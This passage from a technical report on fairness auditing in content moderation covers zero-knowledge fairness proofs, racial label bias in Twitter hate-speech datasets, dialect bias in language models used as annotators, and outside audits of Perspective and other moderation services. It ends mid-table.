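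OATH also relies on people to give true information about themselves, including their group. Lenders can count on legal penalties for false applications, but platforms seldom have this information.

### FairProof: a certificate for one decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is designed for a person who has just received a decision and wants to know whether someone similar would have received the same one. The model's owner gives this person a certificate containing a distance, ε. Anyone of any sex or race whose other features differ from this person's by no more than ε should get the same decision.

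Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and income is the only feature besides sex. The model would accept a woman whose income was 0.3 standard deviations higher, or a man whose income was 0.2 higher. The certificate is the smaller distance, 0.2. It shows fairness only if the model also gives the same answer to a man and a woman with identical incomes. The published algorithm takes the smallest distance without comparing those answers, so an auditor should ask for that comparison separately.

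The neural networks that FairProof covers divide the possible inputs into flat-sided regions, and within each region the model is a linear formula. To find the distance, the owner's software starts in the person's own region and moves outwards, always crossing the nearest side, until it reaches a region where the decision changes. The owner then proves that each step was correct. To reduce computation, the proof uses a cautious estimate of the distance, which may be shorter than the true one.

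FairProof needs a measure of similarity between people but no reference dataset. Yadav and colleagues ignore the protected attributes and weight all other features equally, so stand-ins for race such as postcode count as real differences. A small distance between a person and the model's threshold isn't evidence of discrimination, because every useful model has some people close to its threshold.

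### FairZK: a score from the weights

The owner of a model can use FairZK without running the model on anyone. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, derive an upper limit on the demographic parity gap from the weights and two facts about each feature. One is the difference δ between the two groups' averages. The other, Δ, is the furthest that anyone lies from the average of their own group. Both could come from published statistics, such as a census. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

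**0.25 × |sum of *w*δ| + 0.5 × sum of |*w*|Δ**

where *w* is a feature's weight. Take two features with weights 0.8 and 0.4. The group averages differ by 0.1 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and everyone is within 0.5 of their group's average on both. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.30, so the limit is 0.34. The second term would be just as large if the two groups had identical averages.

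In a neural network the calculation repeats at every layer, and the slack builds up. Zhang and colleagues trained models with different degrees of fairness and compared their measured gaps with the proved limits. The table shows some of them, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1:

| Dataset and model | Measured gap | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression, least fair | 0.192 | 10.32 |
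| Adult, logistic regression, fairest | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Adult, neural network, least fair | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Adult, neural network, middle | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Adult, neural network, fairest | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German credit, neural network, least fair | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |

All the limits Zhang and colleagues report are above 1, so none of them rules anything out. They acknowledge this and suggest using the limits as scores for comparing models of the same design. Within each set of three models, the fairer ones had lower scores, but the scores didn't fall in proportion to the gap. Between the last two Adult networks, the gap fell by more than 90% and the score by only 4%.

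The limit also applies to the groups' average scores, which can be close even when the groups' flag rates are far apart. If everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51, the averages differ by 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everyone in B and no one in A.

### Cost and model size

All three research teams tested their systems on tables of personal data:

| System | Datasets | Largest model | Owner's time for that model |
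|---|---|---|---|
| OATH | Adult, COMPAS, German credit, credit-card defaults, US crime rates | 42.5 million parameters (estimate) | 115 days for a million decisions |
| FairProof | Adult, German credit, credit-card defaults | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes for each decision |
| FairZK | Adult, COMPAS, German credit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds, once |

OATH was much quicker for logistic regression. Certification took between 10 and 157 seconds on a laptop, an audit that checked 7,600 decisions took about 84 minutes, and each request took about a quarter of a second. The figure for the model with 42.5 million parameters is an estimate based on another team's proof system, as is the estimate that proving all one million decisions one by one would take 17 years.

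FairProof's certificates are small, at 43.5 kilobytes for the German data, and a customer can check one in seconds. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines and carrying these bounds through the network. Its system, PANDA, handled image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters in four to six minutes and small text models, one of which sorts medical questions by risk, in about 20 seconds. Because the bounds are approximate, the owner can't always prove a claim that is true. Most of the tests concerned small changes to the input in general, and only one small network came from FairProof. The timings are for versions of the protocols that don't yet hide the model, although Zhong and colleagues expect hiding it to add only a small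 constant factor.

FairZK's proof took 343 seconds to generate on a single laptop core. It was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. Zhang and colleagues describe FairZK as four orders of magnitude faster than OATH, but they are comparing the time FairZK takes to prove one score for a model with the time OATH takes to audit a million decisions. When they rebuilt OATH's 7,600 checks with their own proof software, FairZK was only 11 to 13 times as fast on small neural networks.

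The models that now moderate text are far larger than FairZK's. Qwen3Guard 8B, which Sabadin and colleagues tested, has about 8 billion parameters, 170 times as many as FairZK's largest model. Its structure also differs. FairZK's bounds apply to networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and nobody has shown that they hold for language models.

OATH adapts more easily, because it works with any method of proving that a model made a particular decision. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system that proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that speed, 7,600 checks run one after another would take 79 days, and certification on a reference set of 10,000 posts would take another 104. That might be tolerable for an occasional audit, but a platform that updates its model every few weeks would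 replace each version before its audit finished. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) deals with language models directly and lets an owner prove that committed weights give a stated result on a public set of test texts.

### Trusting the data

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the owner did the right calculation on the committed data, but not that those data resemble the people the model will judge. Suppose that 10% of group B's innocent posts in the reference data are in dialect, compared with 40% on the platform. The model wrongly flags 5% of innocent posts in standard English and 15% of those in dialect. The false positive rate for B is then 6% in the reference data and 9% in use. If the rate for A is 5% in both, a correct proof will show a gap of 1 percentage point when the real gap is 4, even if everyone involved is honest.

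An auditor could supply the reference data instead. Franzese and colleagues allow this, but note that collecting data is expensive and that the owner would then have to trust the auditor's choice. They rely on the third phase, which measures the gap on the people who actually received decisions. This measurement is OATH's main advantage over the other two systems, but in normal use it comes after the sanctions. A platform could measure the gap before sanctioning anyone by running all three phases in shadow mode first.

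FairZK also depends on data, though only on summaries. If the published averages are out of date, or some people fall outside the stated range, the proved limit may not hold for the real population. A text model's features would be numbers that represent words or sentences, and no census publishes group averages for those.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a claimed rate with help from a model owner the auditor doesn't trust. Ignoring constant factors, an auditor working alone needs about 10,000 cases to check a rate to within one percentage point, and has to evaluate the model's output on all of them. With the owner's help, about 100 evaluations are enough. But unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%, the auditor still has to draw about 10,000 fresh cases at random, which Couteau and colleagues say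 is very difficult to guarantee in practice.

They also allow for disagreement over labels, which is common when people judge safety or cultural appropriateness. If the owner's labellers and the auditor's disagree on 3% of posts, the method works only with a tolerance of more than 6 points, twice the disagreement rate. Even full agreement wouldn't rule out label bias.

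## Twitter hate-speech datasets: bias in the training labels

A test for equalised odds depends on accurate labels. Two studies from 2019 found signs of label bias in Twitter datasets used to train hate-speech detectors. Annotators seemed to have marked harmless tweets in African American English as abusive.

### Five datasets and two dialects

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five collections of English tweets that people had labelled for some kind of abuse. Each collection is known by its first author's name, and Davidson had led the team behind one of them. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. They chose a simple method, which adds up weighted counts of words and short phrases, because they expected any bias to come from the data and not from the type of model.

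They then ran all five classifiers on tweets from two sets of users. To form the sets they used the dialect model described earlier, which had learned its word patterns from tweet locations and neighbourhood census figures. Users whose tweets scored at least 80% on average for language typical of Black neighbourhoods supplied 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets. The same rule for white neighbourhoods gave 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. From each set the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets, a technique called bootstrapping, and averaged the share that each classifier put in each class:

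| Dataset | Who labelled it | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson, 2017 | US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
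| Golbeck, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta, 2018 | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The one clear exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data. The classifier gave it to 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones.

Particular words explain part of the gap. A spelling of the n-word that ends in "a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled more than 99% of the tweets containing it offensive or hateful, whichever set they came from. Overall, that classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of about 14 percentage points. That word and the b-word, which the study also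 tested, account for only about 3 of those points.

The study compares flag rates, so on its own it can only show a failure of demographic parity. Nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse, and the classifiers may have flagged more black-aligned tweets because more of them were abusive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the dialect model may rely on some of the same words that annotators associate with abuse, which would artificially widen the gap.

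The Founta team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets on Twitter are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. If at most 3% of the tweets in each set were abusive, the Founta classifier wrongly labelled at least 15% of the non-abusive black-aligned tweets as abusive, and at most about 8% of the non-abusive white-aligned ones. The two false positive rates could be equal only if at least a tenth of the black-aligned tweets were abusive, which seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it.

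### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the labels in the Davidson and Founta datasets. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to have marked it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35).

Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. On held-out tweets from the Davidson dataset, the classifier misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For "abusive" in the Founta dataset, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The 46.3% is imprecise because the sample was small. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the data in the same way and found that the test portion had only 49 African American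 English tweets that annotators had labelled non-toxic.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so they didn't have to infer it from dialect. The Davidson classifier was 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by African American authors as offensive as those by white authors. These tweets had no labels for abuse either.

The study's experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause of the bias. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets from the two datasets in three versions of the task, with five ratings per tweet in each version. One version showed only the text. Another also gave the tweet's likely dialect and told workers to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third asked workers to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of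 the time when they saw only the text, 33.1% when they were given the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. Only the version about race significantly changed their answers about whether the tweet offended them personally.

The labels depended partly on what annotators knew about a tweet's author. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even with the extra information, nearly a third of the answers were still "yes".

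### How biased labels defeat an equalised-odds test

In the moderation example, group A has 900 innocent posts and 100 violations. Suppose annotators mark 90 of the innocent posts as violations, while they label all of B's 800 innocent posts and 200 violations correctly. The table compares a model that copies these labels with a perfect model:

| | A, by recorded labels | B, by recorded labels | A, in reality | B, in reality |
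|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model, false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Copying model, true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect model, false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect model, true positive rate | 53% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that copies the recorded labels satisfies equalised odds exactly when measured against them, although it flags a tenth of group A's innocent posts. A model that classifies every post correctly fails the same test, because 90 of group A's 190 recorded violations are innocent posts, and leaving them unflagged counts as an error.

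The same thing happens with less extreme models. Let *e* be the share of a group's innocent posts that annotators mark as violations. If the model's chance of flagging a post depends only on the post's recorded label, then

**real FPR = (1 − *e*) × recorded FPR + *e* × recorded TPR**

Suppose groups A and B both have a recorded false positive rate of 5% and a recorded true positive rate of 80%, but *e* is 10% for A and 2% for B. The real false positive rates are then 12.5% for A and 6.5% for B. This hidden gap equals the difference in *e* multiplied by the difference between the recorded true and false positive rates, so it grows as the model fits the biased labels better.

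*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves the general result that if annotators make errors at the same rates in every group, a model that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels also has equal true positive rates on the correct ones. This is not guaranteed if the error rates differ by group. The formula also supports Xia and colleagues' point that false positive rates measured against biased labels are lower bounds. The 46.3% that Sap and colleagues found may therefore be too low as well as imprecise.

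Enforcing equalised odds on data with biased labels can make a good model worse. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) flipped 40% of one group's labels and varied the share flipped in the other. The best possible classifier then appears to be right only 60% of the time for the first group, so it violates equalised odds unless the other group's labels are equally bad. A method that enforces equalised odds therefore has to move away from the best classifier. *FairBalance* (2021), which presents a method for reaching equalised odds, lists the reliance on correct labels as a major limitation and assumes that the labels are correct.

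When accuracy is measured against biased labels, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the real gap grows. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline faces in photographs and deliberately drew some of the outlines for women too tightly. When they raised the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the originals. The model had learned more of the error, so it agreed with the bad labels more often.

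An auditor who can't correct the labels can still work out how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, where the labels are wrong for reoffenders whom the police never caught. It works out when the real gap would be smaller than the measured one. This depends partly on whether COMPAS flags uncaught reoffenders more readily than caught ones, which the paper considers unlikely.

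### Where the bias comes from

Annotators' mistakes are only one of several causes, and some of the others would remain even if every label were right.

Most of the five datasets began with a keyword search, because abuse is too rare to find by random sampling. The Davidson team started with thousands of terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech. African American users used some of those terms more often than other people used the rest, so their tweets filled much of the dataset. Xia and colleagues report that annotators had marked 97% of the Davidson test tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta dataset. A classifier trained on such data would learn to associate the dialect with abuse even if annotators had judged every tweet correctly, because the data would contain hardly any harmless tweets in that dialect.

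Annotators also have biases. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Expertise didn't obviously help, since a classifier trained on the Waseem dataset, which activists labelled, flagged black-aligned tweets for sexism about twice as often as white-aligned ones. For the Founta dataset, 48% of the workers were in Venezuela, and nobody checked whether this affected the labels.

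Too few examples of abuse against a group can also leave that group unprotected. In the two Waseem datasets, most of the tweets labelled racist were anti-Muslim, and the two main spellings of the n-word appeared in only 4 and 10 tweets. Davidson and colleagues suspect this is why the classifiers found almost no racism. Black users could then be at a disadvantage both when they post and when they are targeted.

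Slang and spelling can act as proxies for race, as postcodes can in lending. Through these proxies, a model can learn an error that applies to only one group.

### Data bias profiles

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much each of three causes matters. They used seven datasets, five of them tables of personal or neighbourhood data and two of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways:

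- **Underrepresentation:** they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group.
- **Label bias:** they took 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", and changed them to unfavourable ones.
- **Proxies:** they trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other features, then removed the most revealing features one at a time.

They did not alter the test data, so each measured gap reflects the damage to the training data. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in how often people who deserve the favourable outcome get it. In moderation the favourable label is "innocent", so this would be the gap in false positive rates. The proxy score is 0.5 if the features give no information about a person's group and 1 if they identify it perfectly.

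| Dataset and groups | Proxy score | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Crime (neighbourhoods), race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

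Removing the group entirely made a significant difference in only three of the eight comparisons, and in one of these the gap got smaller. Changing the labels had a large effect where proxies were strong, because a model that can tell the groups apart learns to apply the wrong labels to only one of them. In COMPAS and Folktables the model couldn't easily tell them apart, so the error spread to both groups. The gap stayed small, but people in the advantaged group also lost favourable outcomes they deserved.

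Work by Ceccon and colleagues suggests that adding more examples from a neglected group may not fix a dataset. In six of the eight comparisons where a fifth of the favourable labels had been changed, leaving the group out of training produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is weak evidence for leaving any group out and better evidence that new examples need good labels. The researchers recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group mainly for testing.

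Before training, they propose to record three numbers, which together make up a "data bias profile":

1. The difference between the two groups' shares of the dataset.
2. A measure of how much better a trial model separates favourable from unfavourable labels for the advantaged group. Wrong labels should make the other group's cases harder to separate.
3. The proxy score.

All three numbers in the profile can be calculated without a set of correct labels. In tests, each number rose with the kind of damage it was designed to detect and otherwise stayed fairly steady, except that label bias in COMPAS produced almost no rise. The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias, and it can't distinguish wrong labels from a real difference between groups.

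The second measure could also miss dialect bias. Changing some of a group's labels makes that group's labels harder to predict, but annotators who always mark the same slang word as offensive make them easier to predict, so the separation may look excellent. None of the seven datasets consists of text, so nobody has tested this on tweets.

### Checking the labels

The obvious check is to have members of the affected group relabel the data. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this for reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They chose 100 texts for each of three slurs and recruited annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities that the slurs target. Of the 54 people who signed up, 21 finished, and each received a $45 gift card. That comes to $945 for 300 texts, or about $3 a text, not counting the researchers' time. At the same price, relabelling the Davidson dataset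 would cost about $78,000.

The annotators hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.06 for the n-word to 0.21 for the b-word. Telling them to assume that the author belonged to the group barely improved agreement on whether to report a text. Chance and colleagues conclude that group membership alone doesn't give a reliable right answer. The annotators were few, came from networks of AI researchers and received no training, so a clear guideline might produce better agreement. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which used 828 annotators to judge whether posts were toxic to any of eight groups, shows the scale that a broader effort needs.

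An easier step is to keep every annotator's label. Most datasets merge several people's labels into one, often by majority vote, which hides a minority's view. Keeping the separate labels takes almost no extra work, but a dataset's creators also have to ask annotators about race or gender at the start and then protect the answers. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested datasets that include this information and found that sharply divided labels were linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one.

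Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, use individual annotators' labels to check whose view a model reflects. Suppose a model gives a post a 60% probability of being hateful, and one annotator labels it hateful but the majority don't. The squared error of the model's probability is 0.16 against the annotator's label and 0.36 against the majority's, so on this post the model is closer to the annotator. Repeating the calculation for every post and annotator shows which groups' labels a model's predictions tend to match, and how confidently. Some of the 11 models they tested predicted the labels of minority annotators accurately but with low confidence. The method compares groups of annotators, so a platform would need another test to find out whether people from those groups have their own posts wrongly flagged more often.

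A small trusted sample is probably the best value. In the earlier example, only 10% of A's innocent posts are wrongly labelled as violations, but they make up 47% of A's recorded violations. An auditor who has experts relabel 100 recorded violations from each group would find about 47 errors for A and none for B. At Chance and colleagues' price, this would cost about $630. The auditor would need a separate sample of posts recorded as innocent to find violations that annotators had missed.

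Statistical detection needs no new labels at all, only computing time. In the version that Parikh and colleagues adapted, called confident learning, a developer:

1. splits the data into parts and trains a model on all but one;
2. uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeats this for every part;
3. marks a label as suspect if the model strongly favours a different one, where "strongly" means at least as confidently as it usually favours that label in cases that really carry it;
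4. compares the share of suspect labels between groups.

When a quarter of the outlines for women's faces were too tight, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3%. When half were too tight, it reached 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. When all of them were too tight, the signal weakened, because the model had learned the wrong outline and its predictions no longer differed from the labels. Tweets in African American English in the Davidson dataset may be close to that situation, since 97% of those in the test portion have the same label. A label can also look suspect because the case is hard or the model is wrong, so someone still has to check it.

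### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using dialect by adjusting it until a second network got worse at guessing each tweet's dialect, an approach similar to the methods that FARE was meant to improve on. On the Founta dataset, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson dataset, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but the test included only 49 such tweets, so a change of that size means little. The researchers could not remove all trace of dialect without ruining the classifier.

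*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compared several methods on the Founta data. The middle column of the table gives the false positive rate for African American English. The last column uses tweets by people who had stated their race. It gives the difference between the share of Black users' tweets that the model flagged and the share of white users' tweets that it flagged.

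| Method | False positive rate | Racial gap in flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Training that discounts whatever dialect alone predicts | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Training only on the third of tweets that a model finds hardest | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Changing the labels of 954 tweets | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Changing the labels worked best, though the procedure was fairly crude. A language model, GPT-3, rewrote each toxic-labelled tweet from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and on average agreed with 84%. They warn against using this procedure on a real platform, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommend recruiting people who speak the dialect.

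Even this method cut the false positive rate by only a quarter. The resulting classifier also scored slightly worse on the test set, but that may not be a real loss. The test labels had the same bias as the training labels, so a fairer model would disagree with some of them.

### Language models as annotators

Companies increasingly use language models to do the labelling, as TikTok does. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote each of 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and asked each model whether the message was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 were also more likely to label those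 versions angry.

This design avoids the main weakness of the 2019 studies because it doesn't require knowing whether a message is toxic. Two versions of the same message should get the same answer either way. The test is also easy enough for a platform to repeat with every new model. However, 20 pairs is a small set, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so native speakers might find some unnatural. Newer models may also behave differently.

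In a separate test, Törnberg kept the text the same and changed only the person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, yet in the dialect test employability ratings fell by 30 points on average. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. An auditor who tested names alone might conclude that a model was fair, or even too generous.

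Törnberg doubts that the usual safeguard, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, would reveal these effects. It won't if the human annotators share the bias, or if the auditor looks only at overall agreement. Comparing disagreements by dialect would make the check more likely to detect the effects.

### Is there a correct label?

All of this assumes that some labels are wrong, but one can object that offensiveness has no right answer, and some evidence supports the objection. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers given no extra information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. Chance and colleagues found that members of the same community disagree about the same slur. Experts also disagree. Annotators of the Davidson dataset could mark the "-a" spelling of the n-word as offensive,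 and critics replied that African Americans use this spelling too widely for anyone to treat it as offensive. Davidson and colleagues agree when the speaker is African American, but ask what a platform should do when a white user directs the word at a Black user.

*Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a rule. Merging annotators' answers into one label per post loses information under descriptive guidelines but makes sense under prescriptive ones. Sanctions should be based on prescriptive labels, because a platform punishes people for breaking its rules, not for offending an annotator. If the rule permits reclaimed slurs, a label that marks one as a violation is an error.

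Written rules still leave borderline cases, and annotators may apply even a clear rule differently to different dialects. An auditor can partly address this by running the equalised-odds test more than once, for example with labels from all annotators and then with labels only from those who know the dialect. A gap that appears in both tests doesn't depend on which of these two sets of labels is used. If it appears in only one, the auditor should report both results, because the platform has to decide whose reading of the rule to enforce. If annotators who know the dialect are evenly split over a post, there is a good case for not sanctioning its author automatically.

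## Perspective and other moderation services: audits from outside

Researchers could study label bias in the Twitter datasets because the labels were public. Companies that sell moderation services seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to run black-box audits, in which they send texts to a service and examine the output. Researchers have relied most on Perspective, a service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

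### Harmless sentences that name a group

Jigsaw's own researchers reported one of the first problems. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The models were trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 comments containing the word in the dataset, of which 57.4% were labelled toxic, compared with about 10% of comments in general. A model that treated the word itself as toxic would be right on most of those comments, even if every label were correct.

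To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted 51 identity terms into them. Some templates were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all ___"). This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The auditor knows the right label for each sentence in advance and doesn't need to know anything about an author. The researchers then added up how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate:

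sum over all terms of |FPR − FPR(term)|

They did the same for false negatives. If both sums are zero, equalised odds holds across the terms.

As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. This brought the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the rest of the data, separately for short and long comments. The sum for false positives fell by 29% and the sum for false negatives by 16%, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The remedy takes little effort, but it left most of the variation in place and works only for terms that someone has listed.

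### Score measures that need no threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold, which Perspective's customers choose for themselves. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore offered measures that use only the scores. Most of them build on AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Take eight comments, four of which mention a group G:

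| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention G | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |

- **Within G:** both toxic comments outscore both harmless ones, so the AUC is 1.
- **Harmless comments about G against other toxic comments:** three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the harmless 0.7 outscores the toxic 0.6. The AUC is 0.75, and a low value here warns of false positives.
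- **Toxic comments about G against other harmless comments:** all four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. A low value here would warn of missed abuse.

No single threshold separates the harmful comments from the harmless ones in this set of eight, because any threshold that flags the harmful comment scored 0.6 also flags the harmless one scored 0.7. An auditor who looked only at comments about G would miss this problem, since the model separates those perfectly.

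Another measure, the average equality gap, is the chance that a harmless comment about G outscores a harmless comment that isn't about G, minus 0.5. Here it is 0.5, the maximum. If the harmless comments about G had scored 0.3 and 0.4, all three AUCs would be 1, but the gap would still be 0.5. A platform with a strict threshold of 0.25 would then remove both harmless comments about G and keep the other two harmless comments.

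Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective on the template sentences. In version 1, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored below a toxic sentence about another group only 43% of the time. This rose to 91% in version 6, after Jigsaw had added harmless examples. But the average equality gap for "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with that word still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

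They also had crowdworkers label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the groups they mention. The improvement on these comments was mostly in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples. Jigsaw had added no examples about Black or Asian people, and scores for comments about them didn't improve.

### Silent updates and the closure

Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, could compare numbered versions of the model, but most users could not. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without letting users stay on one version or publishing a log of changes.

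RealToxicityPrompts is a set of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the same texts in February 2023 and found that their average toxicity score had dropped by 34% since the set's release in 2020. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by nearly half, and a ranking of 37 language models changed order. Anyone comparing an old audit with a new one could therefore have mistaken a change in the measuring tool for an improvement in a language model's safety.

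The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled them to a test set in which half the comments were toxic. If a comment scoring 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic in that set, a comment with the same score has only about a 17% chance on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic.

Some researchers treated Perspective's scores as correct, both when labelling training data and when grading the models trained on it. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well in such a test, just as a model that copies biased labels can pass a test for equalised odds. Outsiders could measure gaps between groups in Perspective, but they couldn't trace the cause of those gaps because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

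Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users will get no direct help moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others will be able to recheck some old results, but nobody will be able to score a new sentence. The researchers add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that this doesn't make it worse than services nobody can inspect.

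### Five services, five million queries

The broadest audit of such services so far is from 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four datasets in English:

- Civil Comments has fairly long comments from news sites and comes from Jigsaw's own collection.
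- HateXplain has short posts, mostly with explicit hate.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has real posts, many of which rely on stereotypes rather than slurs.
- ToxiGen has mostly machine-written statements whose hate is implicit, such as one that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race.

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts missed:

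| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
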